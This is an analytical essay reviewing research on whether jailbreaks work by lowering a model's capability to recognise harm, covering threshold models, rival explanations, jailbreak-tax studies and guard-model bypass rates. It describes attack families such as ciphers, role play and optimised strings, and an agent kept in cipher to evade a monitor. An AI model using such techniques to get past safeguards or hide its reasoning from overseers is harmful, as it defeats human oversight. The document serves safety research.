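# Whether jailbreaks exploit reduced capability in safety classification

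## What would it mean for a jailbreak to work by reducing capability?

A jailbreak is a prompt, or a change to a prompt, that makes a language model answer a request its developers trained it to refuse. Jailbreaks for ChatGPT spread on social media soon after its release, and developers have trained models against them ever since but have not eliminated them. Researchers still disagree about why they work.

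A model needs some ability to tell a harmful request from a harmless one. One explanation of jailbreaks is that they make a prompt so hard to process that the model might have too little ability left to notice the harm, but still enough to write the answer. This description roughly fits several distinct claims, and evidence for one can count against another, so the explanation must be stated exactly before any experiment can test it.

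### How a model learns to refuse, and how jailbreaks get around it

A language model is first pretrained to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one) across a very large body of text. At that stage it will continue almost any text, harmful or not. Developers then train it to follow instructions, and use human preferences and feedback from other AI systems to train it to refuse certain categories of request. *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (Arditi, Obeso et al., 2024) describes the resulting model as one that obeys benign requests and refuses harmful ones. Refusals tend to use stock phrases, typically an apology and a statement that the model cannot help. *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (Zhao, Huang et al., 2025) follows the common convention of searching for those phrases to count refusals.

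OpenAI has since moved away from a plain yes-or-no boundary. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (2025) describes a training method whose reward penalises unsafe output in proportion to its severity and gives credit for direct and indirect help. Training therefore depends on what the model writes, and no longer only on the apparent intent of the request. A model trained this way may give a partial answer with no actionable detail where an older one would have refused outright. It still has to recognise harm, so the question of how much capability that takes remains, though part of the recognition now concerns the answer rather than the prompt.

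*Jailbroken* (Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt, 2023) gave an early formal definition of jailbreaks. An attacker wants an on-topic response to a prompt P, which asks for something the model's training restricts, and submits a modified prompt P′ to get it. The paper sorts the outcomes into three classes: the model refuses P′, it gives an on-topic answer to P, or the result is unclear, for instance because the model could not understand P′. The third class matters here because a prompt that completely overwhelms a model produces neither a refusal nor a jailbreak.

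The attacks vary a lot. Encodings rewrite the request in a cipher or altered spelling. Role play asks the model to play a character without restrictions, and persuasion adds arguments, appeals to authority or emotional pressure. Optimised strings are token sequences, found by a search procedure, that the attacker attaches to the request. Many-example prompts fill the context with demonstrations of the unwanted behaviour.

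*Guarding the Guardrails* (Giarrusso, Sorokoletova and colleagues, 2025) groups such techniques into seven families according to how they are supposed to work. One family, "cognitive overload", covers prompts whose length or complexity is supposed to draw the model's attention away from its safety constraints. Having a category with this name is not evidence that overload occurs. Wei and colleagues discuss one technique in this family, hiding a request among unrelated instructions, as a case where safety training does not extend to an unfamiliar kind of input. Since both explanations apply to the same prompts, only an account of what happens inside the model could decide between them.

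### Recognising harm and acting on it

Safety classification means sorting requests into those to answer and those to refuse. The model can do this itself, or a separate guard model, such as Llama Guard or OpenAI's moderation tool, can screen prompts or answers for harm. Developers commonly use both, training the model to refuse and then filtering its inputs and outputs after release, according to *Attackers keep finding new ways to fool AI*, Help Net Security's account of the International AI Safety Report. A guard model clearly has a capability of its own, which is often lower than that of the model it protects. The main model usually has no separate component that acts as the classifier, so "classification" there is shorthand for something that training has spread across the network.

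Classification has two parts. In harm recognition, the model represents that a request is harmful. In the refusal step, it turns that recognition into a refusal. *SafeDepth* (2026) makes the same distinction, using the terms "readout" and "action". A model could fail at either part, by missing the harm and answering as usual or by recognizing the harm and answering anyway. A model can also make the reverse error, over-refusal, in which it turns down a harmless request, such as a question about how to kill the lights in a room.

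Both kinds of failure look the same from the outside, so researchers examine the model's activations, the numbers it computes internally as it processes text. They fit a small classifier, called a probe, to test what information the activations carry. Probes are usually evaluated by AUC, the probability that the probe scores a randomly chosen harmful prompt higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. An AUC of 0.5 is chance, and 1 is perfect separation. A high AUC shows that the activations carry information about whether a prompt is harmful, but it doesn't show whether the model uses that information.

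Internal directions help with that. Zhao and colleagues get a harmfulness direction by subtracting the average activations over harmless instructions from the average over harmful ones. *Running Fewer Loops Removes Refusal Behaviour in Recurrent-Depth Language Models* (Azizi, Baghaei Potraghloo et al., 2026) gets a refusal direction the same way, using prompts that the model refused and prompts that it answered. Researchers can then add a direction to the activations, or remove it, and see whether behaviour changes. Unlike reading a probe score, this is a causal test.

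Azizi and colleagues also use a simple behavioural measure, the refusal gap, which is the share of harmful prompts a model refuses minus the share of harmless prompts it refuses. The gap is zero both for a model that refuses every request and for one that answers every request, since neither discriminates between harmful and harmless prompts. In an invented example, a model normally refuses 90% of harmful prompts and 5% of harmless ones, for a gap of 0.85. Damage to the model then lowers the gap to 0.15. The new rates could be 20% and 5%, meaning the model now complies with most harmful requests, or 95% and 80%, meaning it now refuses most requests of both kinds. Only the first change resembles a jailbreak, so reports of the gap should include both rates.

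### The explanation, premise by premise

According to the reduced-capability explanation, jailbreaks succeed by lowering the effective capability available for safety classification below what the task requires. Effective capability is the capability a model can apply to a particular prompt, which may be less than it shows on plain prompts. This explanation has five premises.

1. Refusal depends on safety classification.
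2. Safety classification needs some minimum of capability.
3. The jailbreak lowers the model's effective capability below that minimum.
4. Enough effective capability remains for a useful answer.
5. A model that fails to classify a request complies by default.

The second premise is hard to dispute in general, since a model that cannot parse a sentence cannot judge it. But how high the minimum capability is remains an open question. If a very small model can spot an openly harmful request, a jailbreak would have to reduce a large model's capability enormously to bring it down to that level.

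The closest published statement of the third premise comes from Song, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Hard to Read, Easy to Jailbreak*, who hypothesise that deciphering a hard-to-read input diverts a model's attention from checking it for harm. Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities*, suggest that the overhead of a complex jailbreak may compete for the capacity that multi-step reasoning needs, but they say they did not test this mechanism. Their suggestion also concerns how well the model answers, so applying it to safety classification takes a further step. *Cognitive Load Limits in Large Language Models* (2025) presents a more general theory, in which performance falls as a prompt accumulates "extraneous load", meaning material that the task does not require. On this theory, even a protective instruction to check everything carefully can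 add to the load, because it is also extra text.

The ideas of load and effort come from human psychology, but they could correspond to at least two limits in a network. First, a standard transformer, the architecture behind most current language models, puts every token through the same number of layers. If decoding a difficult input occupies the early layers, fewer remain for anything that depends on the decoded meaning. Second, when a token draws on the text before it, the attention weights in each attention head add up to a fixed total, so irrelevant material can take weight away from the words that make the request harmful. Models that write out their reasoning before answering can partly get around both limits by using more tokens on harder prompts. Neither limit implies that a model's ability to judge harm should suffer before its other abilities do.

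The fourth premise is what separates a jailbreak from mere confusion. Souly, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks*, point out that a model gives useful information when it is both willing and able to, and they built a grading scheme around the two conditions. An answer's score is

(1 − refused) × (specific + convincing) / 2,

where "refused" is 1 for a refusal and 0 otherwise, and the two quality ratings run from 0 to 1. Vague or incoherent text scores zero, the same as a refusal. Wei and colleagues, by contrast, counted any on-topic response and left its quality aside.

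To find out how much a jailbreak reduces a model's ability, researchers need to separate inability from unwillingness. They can wrap harmless exam questions in the jailbreak and see how many the model still gets right. They can also use an unaligned model, one without refusal training, as the baseline for what a model can do. Souly and colleagues used Dolphin, a version of the open model Mixtral 8×7B trained to drop its safety behaviour. The jailbreak tax is the share of normal accuracy lost under a jailbreak. A model that scores 80% on plain questions and 60% on the same questions under a jailbreak has a jailbreak tax of 25%, although the drop is 20 percentage points. The third premise implies that such a tax exists.

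The fifth premise is usually unstated and could be false. It is plausible for current models because pretraining and instruction training both push them towards answering, with refusal as a learned exception. But a developer could train a model to refuse whatever it cannot understand. Reduced capability would then cause over-refusal, so a confusing prompt would make the model safer but less useful. Whoever designs a system with a guard model must likewise decide whether to let through messages the guard cannot read.

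### A worked example with thresholds

A small calculation with hypothetical numbers shows that the premises constrain each other more than one might expect.

Let C be a model's normal capability and L the load that a prompt adds. Effective capability is then

e = C − L.

The model recognises the harm in a request if e is at least r, and it can answer usefully if e is at least a. For the moment, assume that a model which recognises harm always refuses. A useful harmful answer then requires

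a ≤ e < r,

and no value of e can satisfy that unless r is greater than a. In words, recognising the harm has to be more demanding than answering the question.

Suppose a model has capability C = 100, needs r = 40 to recognize a harmful request, and needs a = 60 to answer it usefully. A prompt must add a load of more than 60 to stop the model from recognizing the request, but any load above 40 already leaves too little capability for a useful answer. So no amount of load produces a useful harmful answer. Up to a load of 40, the model refuses a request it could have answered usefully. Between 40 and 60, it still refuses, though it could no longer have answered well. Above 60, it answers, but not usefully.

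Now suppose that the request comes in disguise, so that its purpose no longer shows on the surface and the model has to infer it. Say this raises r to 80 and leaves a at 60. A load of 30 gives e = 70, which is enough to answer and too little to see the harm. In fact any load above 20 and up to 40 will do. The general condition is

C − r < L ≤ C − a.

The explanation is therefore much stronger for disguised requests than for open ones, but the disguise has to hide the harm more than it hides the question. A cipher hides both, since the model must decode the text before it can do anything with it. If the cipher raises a to 85 and r to 80, the window closes again.

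Disguise can also be enough on its own. If it raises r to 110, a model with C = 100 misses the harm even at zero load. The model's capability is too low for the classification, but nothing has reduced that capability, and the jailbreak need not lower the quality of the answer. This is not the third premise, though some people would reasonably call it a capability failure. Evidence that a model has too little capability for a classification does not show that jailbreaks impair models.

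The threshold a depends partly on the grader. In the open request, where r = 40, a lenient grader who accepts any on-topic text might lower a to 30. A load of 65 then leaves e = 35, which is between a and r, so the experimenter records a successful jailbreak. A stricter grader would count the same output as useless. Studies that count every non-refusal as a success will therefore tend to find more support for the reduced-capability explanation than studies that grade the quality of the answer.

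If the prompt stays fixed while the model gets stronger, a given jailbreak should fail on weak models, succeed on middling ones and fail again on strong ones. For the disguised request, with L = 30, r = 80 and a = 60, a model with C below 90 cannot answer usefully, a model with C from 90 up to 110 gives the harmful answer, and a model with C of 110 or more recognises the harm and refuses. An attacker facing a stronger model can add more load. In this arithmetic, the range of loads that work shifts upwards but keeps the same width (r − a). The arithmetic does not show whether real attackers can keep finding prompts that add enough load.

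A defender of the explanation could reply that capability is not a single quantity, and that a prompt might burden the recognition of harm much more than the answering. If the prompt puts a load of 65 on recognition and 20 on answering, the model has 35 left for recognition, below the original threshold of 40, and 80 left for answering, above the original threshold of 60. It therefore misses the harm and answers well. But the explanation now depends mostly on the difference between the two loads, so the defender needs to explain why the prompt burdens recognition more. Without that, "reduced capability" is just another name for the fact that the safety behaviour failed.

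Separate loads arise naturally with guard models, because one system checks for harm and another answers. Suppose the guard has a capability of 50 and the main model 100, with r = 40 and a = 60 as before, and the prompt puts a load of 20 on each. The guard drops to 30 and misses the harm, while the main model drops to 80, which is still enough to answer well. If the guard is the only protection, the attack succeeds even though recognising the harm is easier than answering. If the main model also has refusal training, this second layer stops the attack, because the model still recognises the harm at 80 and refuses.

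So far we have assumed that the model refuses whenever it recognises harm. A variant of the explanation gives refusal its own threshold, s. The model then refuses only if e reaches both r and s, so a useful harmful answer requires e to be at least a and below the larger of r and s. In the open request, r = 40 and a = 60. If s = 80, a load of 30 leaves e = 70, which is well above what the model needs to recognise the harm and enough to answer well, but too low to refuse. The output alone cannot distinguish this case from the disguised request with r = 80, because the same loads produce the same answers in both. Inspecting the model's internals would distinguish them, because the harm signal stays strong in this case.

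Refusing a harmful request may take more capability than recognising one, because a refusal has to overcome the model's strong general tendency to answer and may rely on later stages of processing. Azizi and colleagues treat harm detection, ordinary task ability and refusal as three abilities that can decline at different rates, as the variant requires.

A related experiment lowers C directly, without a jailbreak, for example by giving the model less computation, adding noise, or storing its weights less precisely. For an open request with r = 40, a = 60 and no separate threshold for refusal, a model degraded to C = 50 still refuses, while one degraded to 30 neither refuses nor gives a useful answer. If refusal has a separate threshold of s = 80, a model degraded to 70 gives useful answers to harmful requests in plain language. Degrading a model and watching whether refusals or useful answers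 disappear first is a fairly direct way to learn the order of the thresholds. This can show only that jailbreaks could work by reducing capability.

### Competing objectives and mismatched generalisation

The two best-known rival explanations come from Wei and colleagues. Two years later, *A Domain-Based Taxonomy of Jailbreak Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2025) still treats them as the prominent hypothesis, but notes that the specific reasons for failure remain poorly understood.

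Competing objectives is the idea that a jailbreak sets a model's training to follow instructions against its training to refuse. Developers train a model to continue text plausibly, to do as the user asks, and to avoid harm, and these objectives are usually compatible. A jailbreak makes them conflict, so that refusing would mean disobeying an innocuous-looking instruction or producing a very unlikely continuation of the text. The model's capability can be fully intact, and it can even detect the harm, but the other objectives outweigh its training to refuse.

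Wei and colleagues trace this to the training objective itself. They take as their example InstructGPT, an earlier OpenAI model whose training method GPT-4 builds on. Roughly, its training maximised

reward − β × (drift from the starting model) + γ × (fit to pretraining text),

where β and γ are weights that the developers choose. Safety enters through the reward, and the other two terms pull the model back towards what it did before. The trade-off is there during safety training as well, so a bigger model trained on the same formula inherits it. On this view extra capability does not cure the problem, and loss of capability does not cause it.

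Mismatched generalisation is the idea that jailbreaks work because safety training doesn't cover every kind of input the model can understand. Safety training covers a much narrower range of languages, formats and codes than pretraining does. When an input is covered by pretraining but not by safety training, in the paper's words, "the model responds, but without safety considerations."

Mismatched generalisation is very close to the reduced-capability explanation. In both, the model understands enough to answer, but the safety classification that would work on a plain request fails on this one. They differ in why it fails. Under mismatched generalisation, the model never learned to apply the classification to this kind of input. Giving it more capability on the prompt would not teach it to do so, but extending the safety training would. Under the reduced-capability explanation, the model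 has learned the classification, but the prompt leaves it unable to carry it out. Making the task easier, for instance by having the model first restate the request in plain words, should then bring refusals back without new training.

That test is imperfect because restating a request in plain words also makes the input more familiar. Asking the model directly whether a prompt is harmful has a similar weakness. If it answers correctly, it evidently has the capability, but the question has also made the judgement the main task, which it was not when the model was responding to the jailbreak. A wrong or missing answer is also hard to interpret. *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* (2026) notes that models with some of their weights removed sometimes refuse to say whether a request is harmful, which can hide an ability they still have. The paper's detection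 score averages the rate of "yes" on harmful prompts and the rate of "no" on benign counterparts, so a model that always says "yes" scores only 0.5.

Wei and colleagues come closest to the capability view when they discuss defence. They call for "safety-capability parity", meaning safety mechanisms as sophisticated as the model they protect. If a filter cannot decode a message that the more capable model behind it reads easily, the filter cannot flag what the message contains. This is a capability failure by any standard, and it is the guard-model case from the example above. In the purest form of that case, the filter already lacked the capability before the attack.

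The three mechanisms don't exclude one another. An encoding might work through mismatched generalisation and role play through competing objectives, and a long prompt that combines several techniques could involve all three. The evidence can show which mechanism a given kind of jailbreak depends on, and whether reduced capability contributes anything beyond the other two.

### What each explanation predicts

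Of the four kinds of evidence that bear on the choice, the jailbreak tax tests the third premise most directly. If a jailbreak doesn't reduce performance on demanding tasks, it is hard to argue that it works by impairing the model, unless the impairment is confined to safety classification. The tasks need to be demanding because accuracy on easy questions can stay the same even when effective capability falls quite far. A large drop in performance is only weak evidence that the jailbreak works by impairing the model, because decoding a cipher or keeping up a role could lower accuracy as a side effect while the jailbreak works for another reason.

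Internal harm signals also help distinguish the explanations. A weak signal during a successful jailbreak fits failed recognition, and *Understanding Jailbreak Success* (Ball, Kreuter and Panickssery) examines the suppression of such signals as a possible mechanism common to many jailbreaks. But a persuasive or well-disguised prompt could also weaken the signal by misleading a model whose capability is intact. A strong signal counts against failed recognition and leaves competing objectives and the variant with a separate refusal threshold as candidates. Telling those two apart requires going back to the tax and to direct degradation.

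Mismatched generalisation and reduced capability both predict that a complicated jailbreak will fail on a model too weak to follow it. Reduced capability also predicts that the same prompt will fail again on the most capable models, while mismatched generalisation gives no reason to expect this. The table shows what each explanation predicts in its simple form, assuming that capability lies on a single scale and that models comply by default.

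| Explanation | Jailbreak tax | Direct degradation, no jailbreak | Internal harm signal during a jailbreak | Stronger models |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Reduced capability: recognition fails | Present, unless disguise alone hides the harm | Refusals fall as recognition fails; useful harmful answers appear only if recognising is harder than answering | Weak | A given jailbreak eventually stops working |
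| Reduced capability: refusal step fails | Present | Refusals fall while recognition and useful answers survive | Strong, with a weak refusal signal | A given jailbreak eventually stops working |
| Competing objectives | None needed | No special loss of refusals | Strong, with refusal outweighed | No protection from capability alone |
| Mismatched generalisation | None needed | No special loss of refusals on plain requests | Weak, or strong with no link to refusal | More kinds of input to exploit, unless safety training keeps pace |

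## Do jailbreaks make models less capable?

Many jailbreaks do make models less capable. Researchers have measured losses ranging from almost none to more than 90% of a model's accuracy, depending on the jailbreak, the model and the task. At least in its simple form, the reduced-capability explanation requires such losses, but they could also be a side effect of jailbreaks that work for another reason.

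### Separating ability from willingness

When a jailbroken model gives a poor answer to a harmful request, it may be unable to do better, or its refusal training may still be having some effect. The output can look the same either way. Souly and colleagues encountered this problem in 2024 when they tried to reproduce a published claim that translating requests into Scots Gaelic jailbroke GPT-4 43% of the time. They did get answers, but the full texts were mostly vacuous or incoherent and contained nothing anyone could act on.

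Souly and colleagues then tested 37 jailbreaks on 313 forbidden prompts with GPT-4o, GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama-3.1 70B Instruct, all of which refused the plain prompts by default. They graded the answers for how specific and convincing they were. An attacker who tried every jailbreak and kept the best answer to each prompt would have averaged at least 0.95 out of 1 on all three models. Most individual jailbreaks scored much lower, and usually did much worse than their inventors had reported. Souly and colleagues suspected that the jailbreaks were making the models less capable, and they designed two experiments to test this while holding the models' willingness to answer constant.

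The first experiment tested Dolphin, the unaligned model, on the same 313 forbidden prompts with the same 37 jailbreaks. Dolphin already answers harmful requests, so a jailbreak can't make it more willing, and any drop in its scores should reflect a loss of ability. The second experiment tested GPT-4o on 171 harmless questions drawn at random from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects, with each jailbreak applied to them. GPT-4o has no reason to refuse these questions, so a lower score should again mean lower ability.

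Souly and colleagues then compared these scores with how often each jailbreak avoided a refusal from the three aligned models. Jailbreaks that avoided more refusals tended to cause larger drops in both Dolphin's scores and GPT-4o's exam results.

In the first version of their paper, Souly and colleagues reported that some jailbreaks cut GPT-4's MMLU score from 78% to 35%, even after the researchers excluded responses that picked no valid option. Each MMLU question has four options, so random guessing gets 25%, and GPT-4 scored 10 points above that under those jailbreaks.

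The GPT-4o experiment depends on the assumption that a jailbreak doesn't make the model refuse harmless questions, which may not always be true. The model could refuse a geography question because the prompt around it looks like an attack, and the refusal would count as a wrong answer. With only 171 questions, a score near 50% also has a margin of error of 7 or 8 points, which is small enough to detect a collapse in accuracy but too large to rank jailbreaks with similar effects.

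### The tax on questions with known answers

An answer can be specific and convincing but still be wrong. To check correctness in *The Jailbreak Tax*, Nikolić, Sun and colleagues (2025) used questions with known answers and made models refuse them. They used 1,000 multiple-choice biosecurity questions and 1,000 grade-school maths problems, plus competition maths for some experiments.

The researchers trained Meta's LLaMA 3.1 models on examples of refusals or gave them a system prompt, a standing instruction not to answer questions on the topic. The 70-billion-parameter model then refused 99.6% of the grade-school problems under the system prompt and 95.5% after the training. The baseline was the unmodified model, which answers such questions freely.

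The eight attacks covered most of the known kinds:

- a counter-instruction in the system prompt
- retraining that undoes the refusals
- many-example prompts
- two kinds of optimised text
- translation into other languages
- two methods in which a second language model keeps rewriting the request until it works

The paper defines the jailbreak tax as

JTax = (BaseUtil − JailUtil) / BaseUtil,

where BaseUtil is the baseline model's accuracy and JailUtil is the accuracy under the jailbreak, counting only the questions that the model answered. LLaMA 3.1 70B normally solves 93.9% of the grade-school problems. If it gets only 8.5% of its answers right under a jailbreak, the tax is (93.9 − 8.5) / 93.9, or about 0.91. That is the size of the largest loss Nikolić and colleagues found for this model under the system prompt. The largest loss in the whole study was 92%.

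Because JailUtil leaves out refusals, it doesn't count a failed jailbreak as a loss of accuracy. Suppose a jailbreak works on only half the questions, and the model answers those as accurately as ever. If refusals counted as errors, the model would seem to have lost half its accuracy.

The loss of accuracy varied greatly between attacks. The counter-instruction did not reduce the 70B model's accuracy on either subject, and retraining and many-example prompts reduced it only a little. On grade-school maths, the two rewriting methods caused the largest drops. The jailbroken models often produced fluent working with a mistake in the middle. In one example the right answer was 20 kilograms, but the model answered 7 because it wrongly split a run of shipments between a worker's different pay rates.

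Three of the paper's negative findings matter for the reduced-capability explanation. Nikolić and colleagues found no clear relation between how often an attack succeeded and how much it reduced accuracy. The loss was about as large in the 405-billion-parameter LLaMA as in the 8- and 70-billion-parameter versions. It also didn't clearly increase with problem difficulty. One rewriting method removed more than 80% of the model's accuracy on the hardest competition problems, but both rewriting methods removed even more on the grade-school problems.

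Nikolić and colleagues could largely rule out the possibility that the treatment used to induce refusals had damaged the models before any jailbreak. Attacks that only undid the treatment restored most or all of the original accuracy, so the ability was still there. The treated models also did about as well as the untreated ones on unrelated subjects. For instance, the 8B model scored 83.6% on social science and humanities questions before treatment and 84.6% after it was trained to refuse maths.

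Some of the jailbreak tax may come from the prompt rather than the model. A rewriting method uses a second model, here GPT-4o-mini, to surround the question with a story or an emotional appeal. Nikolić and colleagues told GPT-4o-mini to leave the question unchanged. If it still altered a number or dropped a condition, the target model would give the wrong answer even though its abilities were intact.

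In the tests by Souly and colleagues, the most effective attacks used a second model to rewrite the request or argue for it. Attacks of this kind therefore did best on harmful requests but worst on maths. I suspect much of this difference comes from the tasks. Souly and colleagues chose requests that a person with internet access could answer well in under an hour, and their grader rewarded detail and plausibility. A maths problem has one right answer, so a single mistake can make the response wrong.

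Refusing maths problems is also an artificial stand-in for refusing harmful requests. To get closer to real safety training, Nikolić and colleagues had a language model reword maths problems to mention bombs, drugs or other sensitive subjects. Claude 3.5 Haiku refused 92.8% of them. As a control, they also reworded the problems with unicorns and magic potions, to check that strange vocabulary alone didn't cause errors. The two rewriting methods got Claude to answer more than 99% of the time, and the largest loss of accuracy from any attack was 26%. But calculating a poison dealer's daily takings harms no one, so Claude was arguably over-refusing, and an attack that gets it to answer may be correcting its classification rather than defeating it.

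### Stronger models lose less

Both studies tested models from 2024 or earlier. In May 2026, Zhu and colleagues at Anthropic published measurements for five Claude models, from the small Haiku 4.5 to Opus 4.6. They also tested Opus 4.6 at its maximum thinking setting, which lets it reason at length before it answers.

Zhu and colleagues used 28 jailbreaks, 19 of which were ciphers. The other nine relied on role play, injected instructions, optimised strings and similar techniques. Most came from experienced testers who had attacked deployed safeguards, whereas earlier studies had mainly used academic attacks. The tasks were five multiple-choice benchmarks, most of them in biology, with harmless questions as stand-ins for dangerous ones. For each jailbreak, they tried ten ways of asking the question and kept the best score, since a serious attacker would do the same. They gave the plain questions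 the same ten tries.

The table averages their results over the five benchmarks. The last column averages the five benchmarks' relative losses, so it differs slightly from the relative loss calculated from the other columns.

| Model | Accuracy on plain questions | Accuracy under jailbreaks | Points lost | Share of accuracy lost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Haiku 4.5 | 61.2% | 40.8% | 20.4 | 33.1% |
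| Sonnet 4 | 67.9% | 51.9% | 16.0 | 24.3% |
| Sonnet 4.5 | 70.2% | 57.3% | 12.8 | 18.6% |
| Opus 4.5 | 77.6% | 68.4% | 9.2 | 11.8% |
| Opus 4.6 | 77.8% | 68.8% | 8.9 | 11.4% |
| Opus 4.6, maximum thinking | 83.6% | 76.5% | 7.1 | 7.7% |

Haiku 4.5 lost a third of its accuracy, and Opus 4.6 with maximum thinking lost about 8%. Most of Opus 4.6's loss came from one benchmark, a set of long questions about planning DNA cloning experiments, where its accuracy fell from 97.0% to 73.2%. On the other four benchmarks, it lost about 3.5% of its accuracy on average.

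Guessing hides some of the damage to weak models. The biosecurity benchmark has four options per question, so a model that guesses at random scores about 25%. Haiku's score fell from 82.2% to 55.1%, a relative loss of 33%. Counting only the score above 25%, the loss was 47%. For Opus 4.6 with maximum thinking, the same correction raises the loss only from 2.3% to 3.2%. In some versions of the test, the question was in cipher but the answer options were in plain text, so the model could pick a plausible option without decoding the question.

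Zhu and colleagues may instead have overestimated the loss of capability, because they measured accuracy over the whole benchmark. If a suspicious-looking prompt made a model refuse a harmless question, the refusal would have counted as lost capability.

The trend in the table appears to contradict Nikolić and colleagues, who found that the tax was about the same for larger models. The mix of attacks probably accounts for much of the difference. Most of the Anthropic study's jailbreaks were ciphers, which a stronger model can decode when a weaker one cannot. None of the eight attacks on LLaMA was a cipher, and if a rewriting method garbles the question, a stronger model can't recover the missing information. The LLaMA models were also closer in ability than their sizes suggest. On the plain grade-school problems, the 70B and 405B versions scored 93.9% and 95.1%.

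### Where the loss comes from

A large part of the performance drop on ciphered prompts occurs because models fail to decode them. Zhu and colleagues examined transcripts from three of the models on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, and found a correlation of 0.793 between decoding success and success on the task. Opus 4.5 could decode several ciphers that Haiku 4.5 could not.

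This weakens the jailbreak tax as evidence for the reduced-capability explanation. A model that can't read a harmful request hasn't been jailbroken, and an average over all jailbreaks combines these cases with ones where the model can still answer.

Jailbreaks without ciphers show the loss of capability more directly, because the model can read the question as written. The loss was much smaller on Sonnet 4 than on Haiku 4.5, and it stayed below 10% for all the stronger models in the examples Zhu and colleagues singled out. An optimised string caused almost no loss even on Haiku 4.5.

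Jailbreaks that added more tokens to the question also tended to reduce accuracy more, with a rank correlation of 0.69 across the 28 jailbreaks. (A rank correlation of 1 would mean that ranking the jailbreaks by tokens added and by accuracy lost gave the same order.) The correlation was 0.59 among ciphers and 0.72 among the other jailbreaks. Zhu and colleagues found no significant relation between the loss of accuracy and how unusual the text was, which they measured by how unpredictable each prompt was to Sonnet 4.5.

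That result fits the idea of load quite well. If unfamiliar text were the main problem, the least predictable prompts should have made the answers worse by the largest amount. But Zhu and colleagues measured the effect on the answers, so unfamiliar text could still be why a jailbreak gets past safety training, as in the mismatched generalisation explanation, even if length is what makes the answers worse.

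Jailbreaks also tended to reduce accuracy more on tasks that need more reasoning. Zhu and colleagues ranked the benchmarks by how much each model's accuracy improved from answering immediately to answering under the best prompting method. Reasoning added about 1 point on the biosecurity questions and about 25 on GPQA Diamond. Averaged over all the models, jailbreaks removed 12.0% of the accuracy on the biosecurity questions and 21.8% on GPQA Diamond. The pattern was strong for Sonnet 4.5 and the Opus models and absent for Haiku 4.5, which often failed before it could begin to reason. Zhu and colleagues treat the pattern as suggestive because they had only five benchmarks, which also differ in subject and length. They also cite evidence that models can translate a cipher accurately and still reason badly when they have to write their reasoning in it.

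How much this matters for safety classification depends on how the model recognises harm. If recognising harm resembles recall, as it may for an openly harmful request, a strong model should lose very little of that ability under most jailbreaks, but it could lose more if it has to infer the harm from several clues.

Zhu and colleagues also tested a longer task, in which a version of Opus 4.6 without refusal training worked as a research agent, using tools and delegating to other agents. It scored 58.6% without a jailbreak. Nine jailbreaks lowered that score by between 1.7% and 75.6%. The average loss was 40%, compared with 8–15% for the same model on single questions.

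The 40% figure is preliminary and comes from an unusual set-up. When the researchers applied a cipher to the task, the agent decoded the instructions once and did the rest of the work in plain text, which an outside monitor could have read. They therefore instructed it to keep its reasoning and messages in cipher throughout, and it complied only part of the time. Much of the loss probably comes from the difficulty of working in cipher for many steps, which the agent would have to do to stay hidden from a monitor. The figure is therefore weak evidence about why the model would fail to recognise a harmful request when it first reads one.

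### Does lost capability cause the jailbreak?

The best evidence for a causal link is Souly and colleagues' 2024 finding that the jailbreaks that avoided the most refusals also reduced the model's capability the most. They didn't claim such a link themselves, but used the loss of capability to explain why other researchers had overrated their own jailbreaks.

The pattern could also arise because elaborate prompts have two separate effects. A long prompt with a role to play, a code to decode and a format to follow gives the model more to do, which lowers its accuracy. The same prompt may also make the model less likely to refuse, because it contains an instruction that conflicts with refusing or takes a form that safety training never covered. More elaborate jailbreaks would then tend to succeed more often and lower accuracy more, even if the loss of accuracy contributed nothing to their success.

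Another problem is that, for this comparison, Souly and colleagues identified refusals by searching responses for stock refusal phrases, so incoherent text counted as non-refusal. If a model cannot read a certain cipher and always replies with nonsense, its non-refusal rate is 100% and its exam score falls to the level of guessing. A chart comparing that cipher with a plain prompt that the model always refuses would show a strong link between avoiding refusals and losing capability, even though neither prompt produced any harmful information.

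Their own data suggest that this bias is large. Five people rated 1,361 responses for how fully jailbroken they were. On a scale from 0 to 1, the phrase search overestimated the human ratings by 0.48 on average. When jailbreaks were ranked by effectiveness against GPT-3.5 Turbo, the correlation between the phrase search ranking and the human ranking was −0.39, meaning that jailbreaks ranked higher by the phrase search tended to be ranked lower by people.

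Nikolić and colleagues largely avoided this bias by counting a response as a success only if it gave an answer in the requested format. They found no clear link between success and lost accuracy, except in the largest LLaMA on the biosecurity questions, where the most successful attacks reduced accuracy slightly more. Counting nonsense as success therefore probably produced at least part of the earlier pattern. The comparison isn't conclusive, since eight attacks are too few to rule out a moderate correlation.

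Attacks that succeed with almost no loss of capability are a more direct test, because they would show that jailbreaks don't require a general loss of capability. There are several candidates, but most have limitations. The counter-instruction in the LLaMA experiments cancelled a refusal that came only from another instruction. Retraining changes the model itself, so it isn't a prompt-based jailbreak. Many-example prompts preserved accuracy well, but with the system prompt they worked on fewer than 20% of the biosecurity questions for the 70B model.

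Comparing attacks that work about equally often gives better evidence. On grade-school maths, an optimised string and one of the rewriting methods had similar success rates against the 70B model, but they lowered its accuracy by very different amounts. If refusals failed because the model lost capability, the attack that left it much more capable should have succeeded less often.

The strong attack that reduced accuracy least in the Anthropic study was also an optimised string, which the attacker places in front of the question. Opus 4.6 with maximum thinking lost only 2% of its accuracy under this attack. On the three models that Anthropic protects with its guard model, the guard let through 92–100% of the exchanges in a test with 25 harmful biology prompts. Zhu and colleagues conclude that developers who argue that a model is safe to release shouldn't count on jailbreaks to make it less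 useful to an attacker.

This result is weaker evidence about why models fail to refuse than it looks, because the search procedure optimised the string against the guard, while the small loss of accuracy was in the main model. The string might work by overwhelming the guard, whose capability nobody measured under attack, as in the case of separate loads described earlier. Getting past the guard also doesn't mean that the attacker received a useful answer, since a guard could let through an exchange in which the main model had refused.

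For most of the other jailbreaks, Zhu and colleagues separately measured how much each one lowered the main model's performance on harmless questions and how often it bypassed the guard. Most of the set did not defeat the current guard at all, and a small performance drop from a jailbreak that no longer works is little evidence about what successful jailbreaks require. However, many jailbreaks that badly degraded the main model got almost nothing past the guard, so making a prompt hard to process was clearly not enough to bypass it.

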